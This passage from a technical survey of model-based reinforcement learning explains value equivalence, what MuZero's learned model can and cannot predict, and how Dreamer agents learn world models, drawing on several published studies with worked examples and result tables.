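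A model that is correct for all deterministic policies may still be wrong about stochastic ones, which can move between states in ways that no deterministic policy can. In some environments, the class of models that are correct for deterministic policies is therefore strictly larger than the class that is correct for all policies. Without other information about the environment or the agent, the first class is the largest that guarantees optimal planning. If the designer leaves out one deterministic policy, the model may assign it the wrong value, and that policy could be the only optimal one.

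A model that gives every policy its correct value can still get individual transitions wrong. When Grimm and colleagues ran the best policy in such a model of a randomized Four Rooms, the simulated agent made many diagonal moves, which the real environment doesn't allow, but the errors balanced out in the values. Grimm and colleagues also compared models with limited capacity. As they tightened the limit, models trained to match the values of only the deterministic policies led to better plans than models trained to match the values of all policies.

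The guarantee is demanding because even ten states and four actions give 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, or more than a million. It also holds only for the reward that defines the values. The model that predicts s₃ fully satisfies the condition under the old reward, but under the new reward it gives a value of 0 when the true value is 10.

### What a MuZero-style loss guarantees

MuZero's training unrolls its model for K steps along a recorded sequence of actions and compares the predicted rewards and values with targets from the real game. Grimm and colleagues analyzed a simplified loss for a moment t:

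ℓ = Σ_{k=0}^{K} [ (G_{t+k} − v(z_k))² + (r_{t+k} − r̃(z_k))² ]

Here z_k is the latent state after k simulated steps, and r̃ is the model's predicted reward. The target G_{t+k} is the sum of n real rewards and the discounted value estimate of the state that follows them.

They showed that a constant times the average of this loss is at least

‖ v_π − B̃_π^K v_π ‖²

where π is the policy the agent is following and B̃_π^K means K updates in a row with the model. This second quantity is zero when the model gives π its true value function. Driving the loss toward zero therefore also makes the model proper value equivalent for π. The proof uses squared errors where MuZero sorts values into bins, treats the value found by search as equal to the network's own estimate, and assumes that the largest error in the value function isn't too far above the average error.

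The bound covers only one policy, but guaranteeing optimal planning requires covering every deterministic policy. This gap matters because a planner is meant to evaluate actions that the current policy wouldn't take. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues suggested that MuZero's training covers many policies and functions, and that this might explain why it did better than earlier agents with similar losses. The later proof doesn't establish such broad coverage, and only measurements on trained agents can show how reliable their models are for policies other than the one used to train them.

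Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by storing past policies with their value functions and adding a loss that trained the model to match those too. On 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames of training, this gave what they call a small but significant improvement in the median score relative to human players. Their version of MuZero did not store old game records, and they note that doing so, as other versions do, might provide some of the same benefit. They left open what can be guaranteed when a model is only approximately equivalent, or equivalent for an arbitrary set of policies, as is the case for every agent in practice.

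### Training on samples instead of averages

The definition compares averages, but training usually compares individual samples. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that this can give a wrong model a lower training loss than the true one. They call such a loss uncalibrated. The problem affects value-aware losses of the kind used in MuZero and in Farahmand's 2018 method whenever the model's predictions are random.

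The original values of s₁, s₂ and s₃ (10, 0 and 5) show the effect. Suppose the model is perfect and predicts s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. Training draws one next state from the model and another, independently, from the environment, and squares the difference between their values. The two states differ half the time, so the average loss is 0.5 × 10² = 50. A model that always predicts s₃ is off by 5 every time, so its loss is only 25.

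| | Always predicts s₃ | Predicts s₁ or s₂ at random |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about the next state | never | in distribution |
| Average sampled loss | 25 | 50 |
| Variance of the model's own values | 0 | 25 |
| Loss after correction | 25 | 25 |

The excess is the variance of the model's predicted values. Voelcker and colleagues propose drawing several predictions from the model, estimating this variance and subtracting it from the loss. Both models then have a loss of 25, which comes from randomness in the environment that no model can remove. The corrected loss no longer penalizes the true model, but it doesn't favor it over the one that predicts s₃ either.

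MuZero's loss trains the value function along with the model, which adds a second bias. When the model samples s₁, the target may come from a real visit to s₂. With a perfect stochastic model, s₁ receives targets of 10 and 0 equally often, and so does s₂. The value that minimizes the squared error is 5 for both, so the learned values no longer distinguish the good state from the bad one. Subtracting the variance doesn't fully fix this, because it only ensures that the values are right on average. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with an ordinary method.

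Both problems disappear when the model makes a single definite prediction, as the original MuZero does. Voelcker and colleagues also proved that such a model can be exact for one step even in a random environment, if values and transitions vary continuously over a connected space of states. In the example, if the values run continuously from 0 to 10, some state must have a value of exactly 5, and the model can predict that state. The theorem therefore guarantees that a state like s₃ exists, but it is the right prediction only while the value function stays the same.

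In tests on 1,000 randomly generated problems with few states, the correction made no difference in nearly deterministic environments but reliably gave the lowest value estimation error in more stochastic ones. Voelcker and colleagues then trained agents on seven simulated humanoid and dog tasks. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss for stochastic models on the humanoid tasks and had less effect on the dog tasks.

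Whether stochastic or deterministic models worked better depended on the body being controlled. Stochastic models did better on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. On the humanoid, the best overall results came from deterministic models and a loss that trained only the model. Predicting values wasn't enough for the humanoid agents, which achieved hardly anything without an additional loss that trained the model to predict the next latent state.

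### When costs alone recover the state

A model trained on rewards doesn't have to end up like the one that predicts s₃. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, studied a classical problem in which theory can settle what a reward signal is able to teach. The state x is a vector that changes linearly, and the agent sees only a noisy observation y:

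x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + noise

y_t = C x_t + noise

Here u is the control the agent applies, and A, B and C are fixed matrices it doesn't know. Each step has a cost (a reward with the sign reversed) that is quadratic in the state and the control, and the agent aims to minimize the average cost.

The agent first applies random controls. It takes a window of recent observations and controls, h, and fits a quadratic function hᵀNh to the sum of the costs over the next few steps, with one step for each dimension of the state. It then factors N into MᵀM and uses Mh as its estimate of the state. It fits transitions and costs to these estimates and solves standard equations for the best controller under the fitted model. The agent never learns to predict observations. Tian and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average cost of the resulting controller exceeds the optimum by an amount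 that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the length of the recording.

The proof requires, among other standard conditions, that every component of the state eventually affect the cost. Suppose the state consists of a position and a velocity, and the cost is the square of the position. Let the next position be 0.9 times the sum of the two, and the next velocity 0.9 times the current one. An object at position 0 with velocity 1 has a cost of 0 now and 0.81 one step later. The sum of the two costs therefore depends on velocity, although the cost function does not include it.

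Even then, costs leave one ambiguity, because an object at position 1 moving right has the same cost as one at position −1 moving left. The agent may learn a mirror image of the real state, which is harmless if it uses the same orientation throughout. Tian and colleagues found that a MuZero-style method, which also learns the transitions from costs, may use one orientation for the current state and another for the predicted next state. Each cost prediction is then correct, but the predicted state is in the wrong orientation for the model to predict the step after it. They add a step that aligns the two orientations and note that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead.

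Learning from costs also requires more data. An observation is a vector that depends linearly on the history, whereas a cost is a single number that depends on it quadratically, so there are many more coefficients to estimate. The error bounds depend on the length of the recording in the same way as those for standard methods that learn from observations, but they worsen faster as the system's dimension grows.

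If these conditions hold, the agent recovers the whole state up to a change of coordinates and could in principle use its model for a different cost. The conditions fail if a component of the state, such as a lamp, never affects any cost, because cost data then contain no information about it.

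## MuZero: what its learned model can and cannot predict

MuZero plays board games and video games by searching in a model it learned without being told the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, reported that it matched AlphaZero at all three board games and beat earlier agents' mean and median scores across 57 Atari games. Those results show that the whole agent works, but not how good its model is. The value-equivalence proofs cover only the policy the agent is already following.

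### Three functions

A representation function h encodes recent observations as a latent state. In Go these are the last eight board positions, and in Atari the last 32 frames with the actions that led to them. A dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. A prediction function f takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value:

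z₀ = h(recent observations)

r̃_k, z_k = g(z_{k−1}, a_k)

p_k, v_k = f(z_k)

The agent applies the representation function h once per move, and the search then works entirely with latent states. The dynamics function g gives one next state for each latent state and action, so the original MuZero cannot represent chance outcomes.

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to compute the next position, exclude illegal moves and stop the search when the game is over. MuZero has a list of legal moves only for the current position, so deeper in the search it can include illegal moves or continue past checkmate. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. They also trained it to treat a finished game as a state that never changes, so the predicted value should stay at the final result however far the search continues.

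### One simulation, with numbers

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, with 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation follows a path down the tree until it reaches an action that no earlier simulation has tried. It adds one latent state there and updates the statistics along the path.

For each action a in latent state z, the tree stores the number of visits N, the average return Q and the policy prior's probability P. At each step, the simulation takes the action with the highest score:

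Q̄(z,a) + c · P(z,a) · √(Σ_b N(z,b)) / (1 + N(z,a))

Q̄ is Q rescaled so that the lowest value in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. The factor c starts at 1.25 and reaches only 1.29 after 800 visits. The first term favors actions that have done well so far, and the second favors actions that have a high policy probability but few visits.

Suppose a search has run nine simulations in a game with two actions and no discounting, and the values in the tree range from 0 to 10.

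| Action | Policy prior | Visits | Average return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 7 | 5 | 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 3/8 = 0.875 |
| Right | 0.2 | 2 | 7 | 0.7 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 3/3 = 0.95 |
| Right, then left | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.475 |
| Right, then right | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 1/1 = 0.5 |

The tenth simulation goes right twice, which no earlier simulation did. The dynamics function outputs a reward of 3 and a new latent state, and the prediction function gives that state a value of 6. The average return of the second move is therefore 3 + 6 = 9. The first move had a predicted reward of 4, so the return from the root is 4 + 3 + 6 = 13, and the average return for going right from the root rises from 7 to (2 × 7 + 13)/3 = 9.

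The search has now gone left from the root seven times and right three times. If it stopped here, it would give left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3. Early in training, MuZero samples its move from these probabilities. It also trains the policy network, which had output 0.8 and 0.2, to match them.

The network produces every number in this simulation, so the search cannot detect when a latent state corresponds to no possible position in the game.

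### What the loss leaves out

To train MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues take a stretch of a recorded game, encode the first position, and apply g five times with the actions that the agent really took. The loss adds up three kinds of error over these steps:

L = Σ_{k=0}^{5} [ ℓ_reward(r_{t+k}, r̃_k) + ℓ_value(G_{t+k}, v_k) + ℓ_policy(π_{t+k}, p_k) ] + λ‖θ‖²

Here r is the real reward, and π is the set of visit shares from the search at that step. The last term keeps the weights θ small. In Atari, the value target G is the discounted sum of ten real rewards plus the discounted value that the search estimated for the state after them. In board games, G is the final result. Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the reward term for board games because these give no reward before the end. Training for chess therefore uses only game results and the visit shares from earlier searches.

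MuZero's loss has no term that compares z_k with the observation that actually followed, or with the latent state that h would produce from it. This was deliberate, so that the latent state could hold whatever helps to predict reward, value and policy.

Suppose a latent state consists of two numbers, and f uses only their sum. The encoder h turns the real next position into (1, 4), while the dynamics function g predicts (3, 2). Both sums are 5, so f gives the same policy and value for each, and the loss doesn't penalize the mismatch between the vectors. Because the model is unrolled for several steps, g must also make good predictions from its own outputs, but it can do that without ever matching h's vectors.

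The loss also tests g only on action sequences that the agent played, although a search considers others.

### How far the predictions hold

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured the model's accuracy on both kinds of sequence. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. They saved each agent's weights at several stages of training.

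For a given state and sequence of actions, the error is the absolute difference between the discounted sum of rewards that the environment would give and the sum that the model predicts. It measures only the model's predictions because it leaves out the value network's estimate of what happens after the last action.

They first tested the models on the agent's own policy, the moves it chooses after searching. They looked no further ahead than the models had been unrolled in training, which was ten steps for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five for Breakout. In all three environments, errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their training data. This is consistent with the proof about MuZero's loss, which guarantees equivalence only if training reduces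 the loss to zero.

He and colleagues next computed the error for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, or 256 sequences per state in each game. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error tended to be larger for less likely sequences. This held in all three environments and seemed clearer later in training, possibly because the agents' choices had become more predictable.

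No sensible agent would play many of those sequences, so errors on them might do little harm. He and colleagues therefore used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn similar rewards over only five steps. With a 50-step horizon, errors were much larger and the mismatch between models and policies was more pronounced.

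This third result matters most for planning. A search can improve a policy only if the model correctly predicts that another policy earns more reward. If the model is wrong about the better policy, searching longer won't reliably find it. The agent has to improve its policy in small steps, collecting new data and retraining the model as the policy changes.

### Searching without the policy prior

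He et al. then tested whether the model could support search without guidance from the policy. They compared the trained prior with a uniform one, which gives every action the same probability. To keep the value network from compensating for a bad model, they also replaced its estimates with random rollouts, in which the search plays random actions in the model and adds up the predicted rewards. They limited the planning horizon to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. For comparison, they ran the same searches with the true simulator.

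| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Some success, but well below the true simulator | Better than the policy alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Complete failure | Better than the policy alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Complete failure | No better than the policy alone |

Even where search with the policy prior helped, it improved on the policy much less than search with the true simulator did.

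The selection formula explains how strongly the prior restricts the search. Suppose the policy gives one action a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.02, and the first keeps a rescaled value of 0.6. The search doesn't try the second action until it has visited the first about 640 times. An Atari search, with 50 simulations, never tries it at all. With a uniform prior, it would try the second action after three visits to the first. (During training, MuZero mixes random noise into the prior at the root, so it does sometimes try unlikely actions there.)

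People usually explain the policy prior as a way to save time, because it directs the search to promising moves first. He et al. argue that it also keeps the search where the model is reliable. They measured the model's errors along the search's simulated paths on Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. With the policy prior, the search stayed closer to the policy's preferred actions, and the errors were smaller than with a uniform prior. If the prior only saved time, more simulations should make up for its absence. As the number of simulations increased, the gap between the two priors shrank quickly with the true simulator but not with the learned model.

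The model and the policy are separate functions in MuZero's code, but the model's usefulness depends on the policy. Replacing the policy with one that prefers other actions would send the search into parts of the model with larger errors, even if the dynamics function's weights stayed the same.

He and colleagues also speculate that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the network a more powerful way to represent values and policies, and less by helping it discover new plans. Their experiments fit this idea but don't test it directly.

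The complete failures also come from an unusually hard test. MuZero normally simulates some steps and then relies on the value network, whereas a rollout in Lunar Lander could run far beyond the ten steps on which the model trained, using random actions that the agent would rarely choose. Comparing the model with the true simulator fairly controls for how poorly random play estimates value, but the simulator has no errors to accumulate. The failures show that the model can't replace the environment, but it doesn't have to do that to be useful in its normal role. When the value network was used, the agents did substantially better with search than their policy networks did alone, although He and colleagues point out that the value network may account for some of the improvement.

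The agents were also small, with latent states of eight numbers in Cart Pole and ten in Lunar Lander. All three environments were deterministic and fully observable. *λ-models* (2023) notes that almost all common reinforcement learning benchmarks are deterministic.

He and colleagues also did not test agents with auxiliary losses. For Breakout, they used code from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which added training signals to MuZero, but they turned those signals off. They suggest that richer signals might help a model generalize when data is scarce.

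The results in Go are more favorable to the model. Schrittwieser and colleagues let a trained MuZero search for up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training, and it still matched a search that used the real rules. In Atari, longer searches stopped improving average performance at around 100 simulations, which they thought might be because the model was less accurate than in Go. Both tests used the policy prior, so they don't show whether the Go model would have worked in a search without it.

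### Two paths through the latent space

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained agents small enough for people to look at their latent states directly. Their main example was MountainCar, in which a weak engine has to get a car out of a valley by rocking back and forth. The true state is just a position and a velocity. The agent's latent state had four numbers, which they projected into three dimensions and plotted.

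At the start of training, all the latent states lay in nearly the same place. By the end, they had spread into a curved sheet that preserved much of the original grid of positions and velocities, although no loss term required it. The sheet was stretched in some places and compressed in others. High-value states lay toward one side and low-value states toward the other, even where their positions and velocities were almost the same.

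de Vries and colleagues interpret this as grouping states that the car can easily move between. The plot can't distinguish that from grouping by value, because MountainCar has one starting region and one goal, so states that are close in travel time also have similar values. An environment with several routes to the same reward would be a better test.

They then plotted the same successful run in two ways. For one path, they encoded every real observation with h. For the other, they encoded only the first observation, then applied g once for each action the agent had taken. The two paths separated, with the predicted states in a completely different region of the latent space, so the model's predictions did not match its encodings. This happened repeatedly across experiments.

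As in the linear control problem that Tian and colleagues analyzed, correct reward predictions don't determine the coordinates of the latent state. If latent states for the same situation diverge into two regions, a plan can still be correct, since f may predict accurately from both. But the network then has to learn the same values and policies separately for each region, and an improvement in one may not carry over to the other.

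de Vries and colleagues tried two extra losses to bring the paths together. One penalized the distance between a predicted latent state and the encoding of the real observation. The other trained a decoder to recover the observation from the predicted state. In MountainCar, where reward is rare, agents learned faster with either loss, especially the first, though ordinary MuZero eventually reached the same score. In Cart Pole, which gives a reward at every step, neither helped consistently.

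A further test checked whether the models were still good enough to act on by giving the agents real observations only at intervals, so that they had to rely on their own predictions in between. All of them kept solving MountainCar with gaps of up to ten steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three. One agent with the distance penalty succeeded with gaps of 200 steps, the maximum length of an episode, so it needed only the first observation. These results come from a single repetition, and de Vries and colleagues report large differences between training runs.

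This is compatible with the growing errors in He and colleagues' study, because an agent can choose the right action even when its predicted return is wrong, as long as that action still scores higher than the alternatives. The blindfolded agent was also following its own policy, for which a MuZero model tends to be most accurate.

### Turning latent states back into pictures

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) looked at larger games: Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku (where players try to get five stones in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a decoder that turns a latent state back into a board or a screen to see what the search was predicting.

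Guei and colleagues trained the decoder along with the rest of the agent, and its loss also shaped the latent states. In the Atari games, they gave that loss a weight of 25 and added another that pulled predicted latent states toward encoded ones. These models therefore learned from more than reward, value and policy, and a clear reconstruction from one of them is poor evidence of what information ordinary MuZero would have kept. When the researchers reduced the decoder's weight to 15 or less in Breakout, most of the reconstructions were wrong. In Go, the boards were clear at every setting they tried, with a few misplaced stones at the lower ones.

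They argue that the decoder did not significantly change how well the agents played. With the decoder, the Go agent gained 89 Elo points, Ms. Pacman scores rose from 3,733 to 4,529, and Breakout scores fell from 383 to 359. Hamrick and colleagues had likewise found that a reconstruction loss made MuZero's model slightly more accurate without qualitatively changing its behavior. But similar scores don't imply similar latent states. In the Atari games, the agents without a decoder also kept the other added loss, so the comparison did not include plain MuZero.

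When Guei and colleagues unrolled the models along recorded games, the board-game models did best. Their decoded positions stayed close to the real ones even when the models predicted the whole game from its first position, although individual stones blurred. In the Atari games, the decoded screens followed the real ones for five steps, the length of the training unroll, and then degraded badly. Errors were generally larger on games from early in training, which no longer resembled what the agents encountered.

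In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even from a freshly encoded observation. The ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to a reconstruction loss. The agent could hardly have scored hundreds of points without some information about the ball's position, so its latent state presumably contained more than the picture showed. Decoded pictures can therefore understate what a model has learned, as well as overstate it.

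The decoder also made the states inside a search visible. In one Gomoku position, the tree included illegal moves, such as a stone on an occupied point, and moves played after the game was over. The decoded boards for these states were blurry, but the predicted values remained sensible. After Black had won, White also completed a row of five in the search, and the value still favored Black. Across 500 games, values remained accurate for about ten steps past the end, which is consistent with training the network to treat finished games as unchanging.

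Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero plays well despite an inaccurate model because its search averages many predictions. If one value is 0.3 too high and another 0.3 too low, their average is right. They tested this by averaging predicted values along recorded games. In Go, the averages were considerably more accurate than single predictions. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests that the errors there were mostly in one direction. Such errors can still be harmless if they raise the value of every action equally.

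The test is incomplete because recorded games contain only the moves that the agent chose. He et al. found the largest errors on moves the agent rarely chooses, which a search also has to evaluate. A search also visits an action more often when its estimated value is high, so it tends to favor actions whose values are overestimated. Guei et al. argue mathematically that the search still converges on the best action, but they assume that the average error shrinks toward zero as the search continues. The errors on rarely chosen moves put that assumption in doubt.

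Guei and colleagues also varied the number of simulations. Larger searches strengthened the agents in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. They suggest that errors built up as the search went deeper. Larger searches also try more of the actions to which the policy assigns low probability, and the experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes.

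## Dreamer: a model trained mainly to reconstruct what the agent sees

At every step, Dreamer's loss compares the predicted latent state with what the agent saw next, which MuZero's loss never does. Dreamer's encoder has to keep enough of each image for a decoder to reconstruct it, and its model has to predict that encoding before the image arrives.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the third version of the agent, which used the same settings on more than 150 tasks. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 830% of a human player's, against 693% for MuZero. In Minecraft, a game of mining and building in a randomly generated world, every trained agent found diamonds at some point without human examples, but by the end of training they did so in only 0.4% of episodes.

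### A latent state in two parts

The latent state consists of a memory vector h, which the network computes exactly, and a set of discrete variables z, which it samples at random. At each moment t, with observation x and action a, the model computes

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)

ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)

The sequence model f updates the memory h_t from the previous latent state and action. The encoder q uses the new observation to give probabilities for z_t, while the dynamics predictor p gives probabilities for z_t without the observation. Three more networks take h_t and z_t as input: a decoder reconstructs the observation, a reward predictor outputs the reward r_t, and a third predicts c_t, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends.

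In imagination there is no observation, so the model uses the sample ẑ_t in place of z_t and continues the loop. Sampling lets the model represent chance, which the original MuZero can't do. If a door opens at random half the time, it will be open in about half of the imagined trajectories.

### What the model's loss rewards

The loss for each step has three parts:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

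L_pred = −ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(c_t | h_t, z_t)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ])

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The stop-gradient sign, sg, marks a quantity that training treats as fixed, so the error can't change the weights that produced it.

L_pred trains the latent state to retain whatever helps to predict the image, the reward and the end of the episode. L_dyn pulls the dynamics predictor's output toward the encoder's. L_rep, at a tenth of the weight, pulls the encoder's output toward the dynamics predictor's, which makes the encodings somewhat easier to predict. An encoder could make them trivially easy to predict by discarding the image, so Hafner and colleagues switch off L_dyn and L_rep whenever the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

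Suppose the three lamps in the column of squares now switch on and off at random, still have no effect on reward, and make up the whole observation. If the encoder records them, the dynamics predictor can do no better than even odds on each, so the divergence is 3 × ln 2 = 2.08. If the encoder drops them, the divergence is zero, which the formula raises to 1. Dropping them therefore reduces the weighted L_rep term by 0.1 × 1.08 = 0.11, but increases L_pred by 2.08 because the decoder has to guess. L_dyn would also fall, but the stop-gradient prevents that reduction from influencing how the encoder treats the lamps. Since dropping the lamps increases L_pred by more than it reduces L_rep, training keeps them in the latent state even though they are unpredictable and don't affect reward.

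### Learning to act in imagination

Dreamer's policy (the actor) and value function (the critic) both take the latent state as input. During training, the model and the actor generate 15 imagined steps from each encoded moment of recorded experience, and the reward predictor estimates their rewards.

The critic learns to predict a target return for each imagined state. The target is the predicted reward plus a discounted blend of the critic's estimate (5%) and the target (95%) for the next step. At the last imagined step, the critic's estimate stands in for all later rewards.

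The actor's loss compares the target with the critic's estimate. If the critic estimated 10 and an imagined action leads to a target of 12, the action becomes more likely. A target of 8 would make it less likely. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring. Once trained, the actor chooses actions without search.

The critic also trains, at a lower weight, on recorded trajectories with their real rewards. This is probably how value errors reach the latent state. The published equations don't show this path, but a path must exist, because Hafner and colleagues block gradients from value prediction in one experiment.

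| Source of error | Parts it trains | Does it shape the latent state? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Decoder, encoder, sequence model | Yes |
| Reward and episode end | Their predictors, encoder, sequence model | Yes |
| L_dyn | Dynamics predictor, sequence model | Through the memory h |
| L_rep | Encoder, sequence model | Yes, weakly |
| Critic, imagined steps | Critic | No |
| Critic, recorded steps | Critic, probably encoder and sequence model | Probably |
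| Actor | Actor | No |

The actor's preferences therefore can't directly change what the model predicts. Reward can, through the reward predictor and, in all likelihood, the critic.

### Blocking one signal at a time

To find out how much this matters, Hafner and colleagues trained altered agents on 14 varied tasks. One version stopped the reward and value gradients before they reached the latent state. The reward predictor and critic still learned, but their errors couldn't change the latent state. Another let those gradients through and stopped the reconstruction gradients.

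The results are given as learning curves, with no table of scores. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients, and the reward and value gradients improved it further. In the peer-reviewed version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Hafner and colleagues conclude that Dreamer relies mostly on its model's unsupervised objective and suggest that later versions could pretrain on data without rewards.

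This is better evidence of separation than anything in MuZero's design. An encoder trained without any reward error can still supply what the reward predictor, critic and actor need. But reward also affects the model through the data, and the experiment doesn't remove that influence. The model trains on what the actor collects, and the actor is trained to maximize reward. In Minecraft, an agent can't mine a diamond until it has made an iron pickaxe, so the rewards for earlier items help determine whether the model's training data ever include a diamond being mined. Lambert and colleagues' cartpole models depended on the agent's task in the same way.

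The 14 tasks also measure return on the reward that the agent trained on, not how accurate either model was or whether the latent state would serve another goal. The poor results without reconstruction apply to Dreamer's particular design. *MuDreamer* (2024) drops reconstruction and predicts values and past actions instead. It performs about as well as Dreamer on Atari and simulated control, according to *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), which also omits reconstruction.

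### Dreamer 4: a model before any reward

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which does not use the reward in its first stage of training. Dreamer 4 learns Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with video, mouse movements and key presses, and never acts in the game during training. Its tokenizer, with 400 million weights, compresses each frame, and its dynamics model, with 1.6 billion, predicts the compressed frames.

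| Phase | Weights that change | Weights that stay fixed | What the data add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Tokenizer | Tokenizer | None | Video |
| 1b. Dynamics | Dynamics model | Tokenizer | Actions |
| 2. Agent fine-tuning | Dynamics model, policy and reward outputs | Tokenizer | Tasks and rewards |
| 3. Imagination | Policy and value outputs | Tokenizer, dynamics model, reward output | Nothing; the model generates the trajectories |

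The tokenizer learns by reconstructing whole images with up to 90% of their patches hidden. The dynamics model then learns to recover clean compressed frames from noisy ones, given earlier frames and actions. It also takes a step size as input, which lets it generate a frame in four passes through the network, while typical diffusion models need 64 or more.

Training first uses tasks and rewards in phase 2. Hafner and colleagues used event records in the data to label 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe, each with a reward for success. They gave the dynamics model extra inputs called agent tokens, which carry the current task. The network uses these tokens to predict the human player's next actions and the rewards. The tokens receive information from the rest of the network but don't send any back, so the model's prediction of the next frame can't depend directly on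 the task.

That barrier blocks information, but the weights are still shared, so errors in predicting rewards and actions change the dynamics model in phase 2. Continued training on video is meant to preserve what the model has already learned. Half the training sequences showed a player completing a task, and Hafner and colleagues left these out of the video loss because a model trained on so many successes would make optimistic predictions.

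In phase 3, the policy trains inside the fixed model, using predicted rewards. A penalty keeps it close to a saved copy of the phase 2 policy, which imitates people. The penalty may also keep the policy in situations that the model predicts well, as the policy prior does for MuZero's search, but the published experiments don't test this.

### Seven diamonds in a thousand episodes

Hafner and colleagues tested several agents for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each. Agents started each episode in a random world with no items. One agent learned to imitate the players from scratch. A second learned to imitate them starting from Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, and a third started from Dreamer 4's pretrained world model. The full agent was trained like the third but also practiced in imagination.

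| Success, percent of episodes | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from the world model | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Full Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The jump in success rate from 0.6% to 16.9% for the iron pickaxe shows that features learned by predicting video, without tasks or rewards, are useful for acting. Some of the gain may come from extra data, since the agent trained from scratch saw only the sequences relevant to the tasks. Practice in imagination then raised the rate to 29.0% and cut the average time successful attempts took from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes, but it made almost no difference for easy items.

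The agent was the first to obtain diamonds from recorded data alone, but its seven successful episodes give only a rough idea of its true success rate. That rate also isn't comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because DreamerV3 practiced in the game itself, had simplified crafting actions and broke blocks faster.

Dreamer 4 also had help with long-range planning. It learned how to carry out each step, but during the test it followed a fixed list of 25 steps supplied by people, from mining logs to mining diamonds. The imitation agent built on the world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes with task inputs and 0.1% without them.

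Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4's world model on its own by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that the player never built. A model trained on human play can make this mistake if it absorbs part of the players' policy and predicts what people usually do next instead of what the given actions cause. Dreamer 4 mostly avoided this, even though the actions came from a person rather than the agent's own policy, a mismatch that MuZero's model handled badly.

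### What the background costs

These Dreamer 4 scores come from its developers. Other groups have run DreamerV3 many times, as a baseline and as a component. For example, *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) builds on it and three other world models, each in its own code base. Several of these groups report the same weakness. *R2-Dreamer*, a 2026 successor without a decoder, points out that a reconstruction loss adds up errors over pixels, so large areas of the image dominate it whether or not they matter. *Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) adds that even a perfectly predictable background can use up a model's capacity if it is intricate enough, and reports that DreamerV3 still had this problem. The earlier example with the ball and the flickering background illustrates the same weakness.

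In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of information directly. In their test environment, a geometric figure appears over frames from random videos. The agent's four actions change the figure's color, shape and size, while its position is random at every step. There is no reward. They trained DreamerV3's model in this environment, then trained small networks, called probes, to predict each attribute from the latent state.

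The shape probe's accuracy collapsed over 15 imagined steps, during which the model saw no new images. When the model encoded a new image, however, its latent state recorded the shape's position almost exactly, even though earlier positions don't help predict later ones. DreamerV3 kept the random position for the same reason it would keep the random lamps, but it lost track of something its own actions controlled.

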